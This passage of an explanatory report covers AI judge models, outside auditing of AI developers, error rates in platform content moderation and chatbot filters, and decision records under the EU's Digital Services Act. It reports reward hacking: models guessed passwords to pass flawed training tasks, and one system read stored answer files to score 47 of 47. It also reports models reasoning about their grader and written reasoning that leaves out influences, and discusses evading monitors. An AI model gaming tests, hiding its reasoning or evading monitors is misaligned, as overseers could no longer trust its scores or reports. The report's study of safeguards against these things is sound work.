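Flawed rewards also affect the training of leading models. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, so a model that guessed common passwords did better. On new tasks with the same problem, every Claude model that Anthropic tested always tried to guess the password or find another way in. Anthropic then examined all its training environments for computer use and found that about half rewarded cheating or left openings for it. It had checked them with older models, which weren't capable enough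 to find the loopholes. Manual review caught the problem, while the classifiers meant to detect cheating often couldn't determine whether an action was cheating.

A model can also reason about how it will be graded. Early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the prompts hadn't. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involved gaming the grade. In alignment training, where Anthropic considers such reasoning more worrying, the rate was about 5% by the end.

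### Making the judge an adviser

Wahi proposes that a judge model should advise but not make the final decision. In this design, one model diagnoses failures and a second drafts a change to the instructions. Fixed rules then reject the draft if it makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the required format. A third model reviews whatever passes, but it can't overrule a rejection. The software then applies the change, reruns the test cases, and reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped.

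Two further safeguards deal with cheating. When the test set is large enough, the software sets aside some cases at the start and hides them from the models that propose and review changes. It reports only the overall pass rate on these cases. The test set also includes planted cases that a system could pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a warning sign. Wahi got this idea by accident, when one system scored 47 out of 47, including a case whose expected answer made no sense. The system had found stored files with the answers, and without access to them it scored 68%.

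Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed both the fixed rules and the reviewing model, which could read a proposed change but could not determine its effects. Only the new test run showed that these six changes made results worse. One change had cut a pass rate from 89% to 33%.

Wahi acknowledges the limits of this evidence. All the models came from one family, the results come from single runs, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders can't examine the systems. The fixed rules catch only problems that someone anticipated. The model that drafts changes can also learn from each rejection what the reviewing model will accept.

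The best evidence that the improvements were real comes from a set of 100 contract cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. But there were only 19 hidden cases, so 10.5 points is two cases. A judge model also decided whether each case passed, in both groups. Hidden cases can expose memorised answers, but not a trick that works on the judge in visible and hidden cases alike. Unless people label some of the hidden cases, the final test run on tasks like this therefore restores much of the reliance on the judge that the design was meant to remove.

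Similarly, Anthropic mostly keeps the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios of its alignment tests out of training, which prevents a model from learning the test directly. But if developers keep adjusting training until audit scores improve, they will still select to some extent for behaviour that the judge model overrates.

### What outsiders can check

To check a developer's own tests, rather than test the model independently, an outsider needs the scenarios, the transcripts, and the judge model's instructions and scores. The outsider also has to be free to choose which transcripts people will label.

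Open-source tools let outsiders do some of this testing. Anthropic has handed development of one such tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results will be independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 scenarios, and anyone with access to a model can run them, replace the judge model and read every transcript. But outsiders can't use it to reproduce Anthropic's internal audit, which draws on the company's own code and on real sessions from its staff.

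A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

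Of the current arrangements, METR's gives outsiders the best chance of checking an automated audit. They have access like an employee's, so they should be able to compare the judge's scores with the transcripts and read the discussions behind a published claim. Six people can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, but they could label a random sample and publish the judge's error rate. Whether they do depends on METR's priorities as well as its access. The right to redact matters less for an error rate than for a description of an incident, because a single percentage is unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

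OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations but sets tighter limits. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. An assessor can check the flags from the 54,000 coding tasks only if its scope covers them. A delay could also mean that a critical finding comes out after a model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

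Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set up internal safety teams, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before there is a standard for them to apply.

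How much the accord helps with automated tests will depend on what those standards require. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a company ran its tests, kept the results and had someone sign them off without reading a single transcript. To check whether the judge model was right, the auditor would need access to the transcripts and people qualified to label them.

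## How automated moderation decides and how often it is wrong

When someone uploads a post to a large platform, software compares it with material the platform has already banned and runs classifiers on it. A language model may then review posts the classifiers flag. If the platform removes the post, the account may get a strike, and enough strikes lead to a ban. Platforms publish figures on how often these decisions are wrong, but they take some work to interpret.

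### Banks of known material

A matching bank is a store of hashes, digital fingerprints that software computes from images and videos. If a new upload's hash is close enough to one in the bank, the software acts on the upload. This method, which PhotoDNA uses, is fast and cheap to run, and it suits material that is unacceptable wherever it appears, such as a known child abuse video. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2022), a digital-rights group, notes that Meta runs its own banks and takes part in a database that companies share to find terrorist content.

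Software that matches posts against a bank of violating images doesn't assess context, so its accuracy depends on whether the images belong in the bank. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta later added the cartoon to a bank by mistake. In January 2022, the software matched the user's post and removed it, along with other people's copies. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

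In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta explains that it removed the post under its rules on dangerous organisations, then upheld the removal under its rules on incitement when the user appealed, before the case reached the Board. The disagreement between the two reviews over which rule the cartoon broke might have prompted a check on whether it broke any rule.

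A small share of wrong entries can cause a large share of wrong removals. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 entries in a bank are mistakes, and that people share the wrongly banked images more widely, as they might with a popular political cartoon:

| | Entries | Matches per entry | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 990 | 20 | 19,800 |
| Wrong entries | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 24,800 |

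Only 1% of the entries are wrong, but they cause 20% of the removals. The bank would therefore score much better in an audit that sampled entries than in one that sampled removals.

The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. Meta declined, arguing that figures for one component could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, later steps repeatedly found the error but didn't correct its cause. Meta did agree to extend a better remedy, an "appeals circuit breaker", which some of its teams were already adopting. It pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can check the entry itself. This would probably have caught the cartoon early, but it can't catch a wrong entry if the people affected don't appeal.

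### Setting the threshold

Banks find only copies and near-copies, so platforms use classifiers for everything else. Someone has to choose the score at which a classifier acts. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, L the harm of leaving a violating post up, and W the harm of removing an acceptable one. Leaving the post up has an expected harm of p × L, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W. Removal does less harm when:

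p > W / (W + L)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as missing a violation, the threshold for removal should be a 50% probability that the post breaks the rules. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 90%. For child abuse material, where a miss might be 19 times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should be 5%. Choosing a threshold therefore implies a judgment about which mistake is worse, even if nobody wrote that judgment down.

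The formula assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation, but real scores don't always match the actual chance. A classifier trained mostly on English might give a score of 0.9 to a group of English posts and a group of Arabic posts, when nine in ten of the English posts break the rule but only six in ten of the Arabic posts do. With one threshold for both languages, one in ten of the English removals at that score would be wrong, compared with four in ten of the Arabic removals.

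Software bugs can also cause wrongful removals. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of acceptable items the company removed during "a very brief period" in late 2025. It did not say how many posts that was.

### Language models that read the policy

A classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule usually means labelling new examples. With a language model, the software sends the written policy and the post, perhaps with the surrounding conversation, and requests a decision. When the policy changes, staff can edit the prompt the same day. The model can also consider a caption and picture together, and it can cite the part of the policy it applied.

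The judge models described earlier changed their verdicts after small edits to their instructions, and a moderation model may do the same. Editing one sentence of its prompt could alter decisions on millions of posts overnight. Testing the new prompt on posts that people have already labelled would catch many of these changes before they took effect.

Coded language is another difficulty. In October 2026 CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, gave the Oversight Board the example of an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its overlaid text combined the number six million with a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. Many people would understand the post at once, and a current language model might too. The example shows why coded language is hard to moderate, but it doesn't measure how often models fail to recognize it.

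The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta aimed to hand more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats to AI by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). This figure is a share of the workload, although Hutchinson (2026) described it as a share of staff in the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

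### From strikes to bans

On many platforms each removal adds a strike to the account, and penalties grow until the platform closes it. This means that a modest difference in error rates can become a very large difference in bans. Suppose a platform bans anyone who gets five strikes in a year. If a user who never breaks the rules can expect m wrongful strikes a year, and those strikes are independent, the chance of a wrongful ban is:

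1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

If a user posts 1,000 acceptable items a year and the software wrongly removes 0.1% of them, that user can expect one wrongful strike and has about a 0.4% chance of a ban. Suppose a second user posts just as often but writes in a dialect the software handles badly, and loses 0.5% of posts. That user can expect five wrongful strikes and has a 56% chance of a ban, which is about 150 times the first user's risk for an error rate five times as high.

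Successful appeals and expiring strikes would lower both figures. But wrongful strikes are often not independent. Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new ones, so if each match counted as a strike, someone who had posted the police cartoon five times could have lost their account because of one mistaken entry. A platform may also ban an account immediately for the most serious violations, in which case a single false positive is enough to lose the account.

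In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This human review happens only after the user has lost the account, and only if they appeal.

### Filters on chatbots

AI companies run similar software on their own chatbots. An output filter checks an answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the chatbot partway, for example if the answer starts to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Filters have to be fast and cheap to run because they check every conversation, including the vast majority that are harmless.

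Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a two-stage system. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one that uses more compute. The stronger classifier evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation, since a harmful answer can look innocent by itself. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for a version from a year earlier.

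Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so a refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 wrongly blocked exchanges per million. If ten exchanges per million were truly dangerous and the filter caught them all, only 10 of its 510 blocks, or 2%, would be correct. That may still be acceptable when a miss could help someone build a weapon. A blocked user can often rephrase the question, so one mistake does less harm than the loss of an account. But the mistakes will affect some users more than others. A filter for biological weapons is far more likely to interrupt a microbiologist than someone planning a holiday, and how much more likely can't be calculated from the average over all traffic.

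### Choosing the denominator

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. The first figure is much lower because it is a share of all content posted, not just of the content removed.

The total was "hundreds of billions" of items. 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months, but that is only an upper limit. The number of removals gives a better idea of the real figure. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook every quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts overall precision at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. At 91%, every 200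 million removals would include about 18 million mistakes.

This is a rough estimate, since spam may have a different precision from other violations. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals of that kind, and adds up the results. This is sound practice, and the total number of wrongful removals is more useful to a regulator than either percentage. A person who is about to post cares most about the share of all posts that Meta wrongly removes. The one-in-ten figure is more useful to someone whose post was just removed, because it gives the chance, before anyone reviews the post, that the removal was wrong.

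A drop in mistakes doesn't prove that the software has become more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta's wrongful removals fell by half between the end of 2024 and mid-2025, while its total removals fell by as much as 50%. If both fell by half, the share of removals that were wrong stayed the same, and the drop in mistakes may simply have come from removing less. Users still benefited, because fewer of them lost acceptable posts and, in most areas, Meta found about as much violating content on its platforms as before.

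### TikTok's figures

TikTok reported removing about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok wrote that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct" (quoted in Social Media Today, 2026). Those percentages imply about 105 million automated removals, of which 2.4% were mistakes, or roughly 2.5 million in total and nearly 14,000 a day.

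The 112 million can't be compared directly with earlier totals, such as the 21.2 million removals TikTok reported a year before. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) reports that this was the first count to include comments, along with videos, livestreams, advertisements and product listings. If comments are easier to judge than videos, including them would also raise the overall precision, even if decisions about videos were no more accurate.

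The meaning of "confirmed" matters even more. In its first report under the same EU law, TikTok (2023) treated the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If it still does, a wrongful removal counts as correct unless someone successfully appeals it. Suppose the software removes 1,000,000 items, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal a quarter of the wrongful removals and win every time, TikTok would find 25,000 mistakes and report that 97.5% of decisions were correct, when only 90% were.

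Meta uses a better method, which finds mistakes whether or not the user complained. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed items as violating or not. A second person may check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. Because the companies use different methods, TikTok's 97.6% and Meta's 91% are not evidence that TikTok moderates more accurately.

Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026) says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, and later reinstated 8.4 million of them. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of removals but only about 0.02% of uploads, so the rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the previous quarter, 4.4% of removed videos were reinstated, based on the totals in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community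 guidelines enforcement report*. These shares of removals are roughly double the 2.4% in the EU report. The worldwide figures cover different places and kinds of content and include removals by people, so they don't contradict the EU figure, but the difference is a reason not to quote 97.6% as TikTok's accuracy in general.

The reported share of moderation decisions that are automated depends on who counts them and how. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the EU reports of eight large platforms for the same half-year and found problems with consistency and completeness in all of them. It also cites earlier research showing that Facebook, Instagram and X described much of their moderation as solely automated in their periodic reports, but not in the matching entries they sent to the EU's public database.

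### Meta's AI and Meta's reviewers

An automated system that makes millions of mistakes may still be better than the people it replaces, and Meta says its newer AI systems are. Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, in its latest tests, they made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Improving on both at once is impressive, because only lowering the threshold for removing posts would find more violations but also remove more acceptable posts. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and human reviewers make 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, the AI would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%.

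Meta claims much larger gains in some areas. In March it reported that, in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI systems found twice as many violations as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The 13% average suggests that the gains elsewhere were much smaller, or that the newer tests measured something different.

Meta has not published how many posts it used in the tests, how it chose them, which languages and policies they covered, or the margin of error. It also has not said who decided the right answers, or whether a mistake means a wrongful removal, a missed violation or either. Meta says it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions are the standard, no model can beat them, so the humans who made more mistakes were presumably other people, perhaps outside contractors working quickly. A model that beats those contractors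 might not beat an expert who has more time for each post.

Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems often fail to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams were half their former size. One employee called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions and expected their removal to cause mistakes. Another account of the Guardian's reporting, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.

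These accounts also have weaknesses. The employees see the cases that go wrong, and they have reason to be critical because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. Repro Uncensored can log only the takedowns it hears about, and a monthly rate six times as high could partly reflect more people reporting takedowns or a busier political calendar. Its count also doesn't separate bans by the new systems from bans by older ones.

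Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose the error rate is the same for all cases at first, then falls by 20% in nine-tenths of them and rises by 50% in the remaining tenth. Total mistakes would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the original number, a drop of 13%. An engineer looking at the average would see an improvement even if an employee handling complaints in the worst-served languages saw 50% more mistakes. Results broken down by language and policy would settle most of the dispute, and Meta must have at least some of them.

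The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the new systems make. If they make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 20% more decisions, total mistakes rise by about 4%.

Meta's published precision figures combine the decisions of software and human reviewers, so they don't show whether software is more accurate than people either. Precision on Instagram was above 87% in the third quarter of 2025 and around 92% by mid-2026. If Meta measured it the same way both times, precision improved, but the improvement could have come from the new models, better training for reviewers, or Meta choosing to remove less.

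### Measuring what the system misses

Precision covers only what a platform removes. For violations that stay up, Meta measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples views, more heavily where violations are more likely, and has people label the content. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views showed violating content, prevalence would be 0.20%. Counting views rather than posts makes sense because a violating post that a million people see does more damage than one nobody sees.

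In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The practical case is strong, because violations are so rare that a good estimate needs far more labels than people can cheaply provide. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest already measures prevalence daily, using a language model to label a random sample of content according to written policy prompts. The sampling favours risky and widely seen content, and the estimate is corrected to remove the bias this would cause.

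Even with an unbiased sample, measured prevalence will probably be too low if the model labeling the posts is similar to the one that moderates them. Violating posts that are still up are mostly ones the moderation model missed, and a similar model will tend to miss them too. Suppose true prevalence is 0.20% and the labeling model misses half of the remaining violations. If it makes no other mistakes, measured prevalence will be 0.10%. Making the two models more similar would lower the figure further, even if no more violating posts were removed.

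Meta's reports show that prevalence estimates are sensitive to who does the labelling. Measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which affect how people label the samples. Replacing some of those people with a model is a bigger change than retraining them, so it could also change the estimates.

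By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models it had deployed "to close enforcement gaps". Meta may well be right, but this was the first report after the March announcement, and if models also labelled the samples, part of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta could check this by having people and models label the same views during the changeover and publishing both results. After that, a smaller random sample with human labels would be enough to correct the model's estimate.

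### Errors by language and group

The best-known figure on language, from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, is that Meta's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted as terrorist were harmless, not that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. Meta has since replaced or retrained much of the software, so the figure doesn't show how accurate its current systems are.

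Newer evidence concerns the causes of such errors more than their rate. The EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found mistakes and bias in labelled datasets for Kiswahili and for Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in North Africa. Companies had hired too few annotators who speak these languages, and the languages keep changing. A model trained on bad labels learns the annotators' mistakes, and if the same pool of annotators also labels the test data, the model will score well for repeating them.

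Meta's newer systems cover far more languages than its older ones, but covering a language doesn't guarantee judging it accurately. Large language models learn from a great deal of ordinary text and need fewer labelled examples, so the gap in accuracy between languages may be narrower than it was. The Meta employees' complaints suggest that it hasn't closed. Current error rates for each major language would show how large the gap is, but Meta's headline precision figures are global.

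Even if a classifier has the same error rates on violating and acceptable posts in every language, a larger share of its flags will be wrong in languages where violations are rarer. The classifier from the beginning of this report caught 60% of violations and wrongly flagged about 0.6% of acceptable posts. When 100 of 10,000 posts broke the rules, half of its flags were correct. In a language where only 20 of 10,000 posts break the rules, it would catch 12 of them and still flag about 60 acceptable posts. Five out of six flags would then be wrong, and speakers of that language would have good reason to call the software unreliable.

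Moderation can also go wrong for groups whose ordinary posts resemble violations. The EFF describes repeated cases in which platforms classed LGBTQ+ content as adult or explicit. People who document wars post the same images as people who celebrate them, and the difference may lie in the caption or in who runs the account. Wrongly removing documentation of war can do harm well beyond the user's own loss. In a 2020 report quoted by the EFF, Human Rights Watch warned that evidence of serious crimes may be lost through such removals and that nobody can tell how much.

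## What records an auditor needs to reconstruct an automated decision

To judge whether a platform was right to remove a war video, an auditor needs the video. The auditor also needs to know how the removal came about, because a badly trained classifier, a threshold set too low or a reviewer who couldn't read the caption could all cause the same wrong removal, and each needs a different remedy.

### The records of one decision

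| Record | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The item as it stood, with its caption and the surrounding conversation | Whether it broke the rule |
| The rule in force that day | Whether the decision followed the policy of the time |
| The model's version, settings and instructions | Which system produced the verdict, and which other decisions may have the same fault |
| The score and the threshold | Whether the case was borderline, and whether the classifier or the choice of threshold caused the error |
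| Any other model's verdict, and what that model saw | Whether the second check was a separate judgement or an echo of the first |
| Any human action, with its time and the material on the person's screen | Whether a person considered the case or only clicked a button |
| The notice sent to the user | Whether the user learned the reason and could appeal |

An auditor can learn little from a score without the threshold it was compared to. Suppose the Al-Shifa video scored 0.83 for graphic content, and Meta had just lowered its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 (these numbers are invented). An auditor with only the score would probably blame the classifier. An auditor who also had the old and new thresholds could see that the video would have stayed up a month earlier, and could question whoever lowered the threshold.

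When software matches a post against a bank of banned images, the auditor needs the bank entry and the name of whoever added it. Without the entry, each removal of the Colombian police cartoon would look like a separate mistake. Records of human review need similar detail. In the Brazilian emoji case, an auditor who saw only "human review: no violation" would not have learned that the reviewer didn't know Portuguese.

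*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a general test for such records. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, repeat it (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions for a record to answer from these uses. Some of these questions go beyond the table, including what the decision does not establish. For example, a removal under a platform's own terms does not establish that the post was illegal.

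Software can check that every field in a record has an entry, but not that the entries are true. Brandes took an invented record of a disputed decision, rewrote the dissenting votes as agreement, and ran four automatic checks on it. The false record passed all four, and only a comparison with a log written by someone else would have exposed it. A second invented record truthfully described a decision in which the system had misapplied its rule. It also passed, although a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence.

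False records are also a practical problem. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

The platform should also write the record when it makes the decision. American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. Platforms can change their reasons too, as Meta did when it removed the police cartoon under one rule and upheld the removal under another. An auditor can detect such a change only if the platform recorded both reasons when it gave them.

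### Running the model again

An auditor who has the post and the model can run the model again. This works well for a classifier if the platform has archived the right version, because the same input gives almost exactly the same score. Language models are less repeatable because each word is usually drawn at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If a model would remove a borderline post 70% of the time and the post was removed, a rerun has a 30% chance of leaving it up, even if nothing has changed.

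An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random choice turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many requests arrive together. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations to remove the effect of other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. The 80 different answers were the same for roughly the first hundred words, so a one-word verdict would probably vary less, except in very close cases.

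Changes to the model or its instructions are a bigger obstacle to rerunning a decision. A platform that rents a model may request it by a general name, which the developer can later assign to a newer version. The developer may also retire the old version, or the platform's staff may edit the instructions. A rerun then no longer uses the system that made the original decision, and if the two results differ, either could be wrong.

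An auditor can faithfully rerun a decision only if the platform has recorded the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt, and someone has kept the model. A platform can archive its own models or any open-weight model. For a rented model, it would need a contract that keeps the version available until the audit period ends. The platform should also store the original output, because a rerun can't prove what the model wrote the first time.

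Reruns can also show how stable a decision was. If the archived model removes a post in only 55 of 100 runs, the original decision could almost as easily have gone the other way, and the platform should probably have sent the post to a human reviewer.

### Explanations written by models

A language model can write a reason for each decision, but that reason may not be an accurate record of how the model decided. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. A moderation model might similarly be influenced by an account's name without mentioning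 it.

Explanations that a model writes afterwards can also be wrong because they don't describe the steps the model used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it gave a plausible but inaccurate explanation, describing the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one.

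Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). On tasks that required working through several steps in writing, the models they tested needed considerable help to hide their reasoning from a monitor. This gives auditors some reason to trust the written reasoning of AI agents on long tasks, but less reason to trust it in moderation, where a model can often judge a short post without writing anything first.

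The 2026 evidence covered earlier is less direct and mixed. GPT-4o rejected far more correct code when it had to explain its verdicts. So if a platform uses one request to remove a post and another to get an explanation, the explanation may come from a process that would have decided differently. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's. But the judge models in the restaurant experiment nearly always identified the real fault when they rejected a bad recommendation.

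A model's explanation can help an auditor check a decision, even though a fluent explanation doesn't prove how the model reached it. If the recorded reason for removing a post is that it praises an attack, the auditor can read the post and see whether it does. If so, the removal may be justified whatever caused it. To find the cause, the auditor can rerun the model with one feature changed at a time, such as the account's name or the dialect, and see whether the verdict changes. This tests for bias better than reading explanations does, because a biased model could produce a respectable reason every time.

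### The EU's public database

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has provided the largest test of decision records so far. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts content or an account must send the user a statement of reasons. It must also submit the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. According to Brandes, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on November 16, 2026.

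According to the European Commission's *API and Schema* page, platforms reporting a moderation decision to the Commission's database must give the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, a category of violation, an explanation, and the facts they relied on. They must also state whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The schema has no field for the model, its version, the score or the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the database doesn't contain the moderated content. An auditor could learn from the database that software removed a video for breaking a platform's terms, but not which software, how high the video scored or what it showed.

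The automation fields are hard to interpret because platforms seem to define the terms differently. On the database's home page, the European Commission reports that 43% of 3.8 billion decisions over an undated six-month period were fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation.

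X marked almost all its decisions as manual, yet nearly all took effect the day the user posted the content. Most concerned AI-generated or manipulated media, which people can't easily find by hand that quickly. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, found the same contradiction in 439 million statements from the database's first four months, so it has lasted at least two years.

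Counts of decisions disagree as well. Platforms also publish periodic reports under the DSA, and Trujillo's team compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

| Second half of 2025 | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
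| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies produce the two sources through partly separate processes. If YouTube's own report is right, more than 99% of these decisions are missing from the database, so an auditor who drew a random sample from it could not select them.

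Similar gaps have appeared before. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) studied 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days. According to Papaevangelou and Votta, it found that X had submitted 466,000 statements while reporting over two million actions for the same period.

The periodic reports must give the accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language, but only Facebook's and Instagram's covered all 24. Facebook's overall accuracy rounded to 100%, while its recall was 52%. YouTube gave an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content and a recall of 0.15%, which would mean its software missed nearly every violation. The recall figure could be a reporting error, but nobody can tell from the published figures.

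### Statements with few reasons

Most statements give little detail about the rule. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and estimated that over 99.8% relied on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms must also pick a category, but one option is a catch-all, now called "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

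*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. The eight platforms used the catch-all for 41% of statements on average, compared with 43% when the database began. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that could have added detail.

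The design of the form is partly to blame. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all has its own subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the platform's terms, so both labels are true and the form doesn't tell the platform which to prefer. (Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort platforms' policies into the categories, but it agreed poorly with a human reader, so the form itself is the better evidence.)

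A more specific label can help an auditor explain a spike in removals. Tessa and colleagues found one at LinkedIn on September 11, 2024. Because LinkedIn had used the category for elections and civic discourse, they could link the spike to misleading comments about elections that users had posted about 45 days earlier. They couldn't explain a similar spike at Facebook, because Facebook's statements cited only a broad section of Meta's terms.

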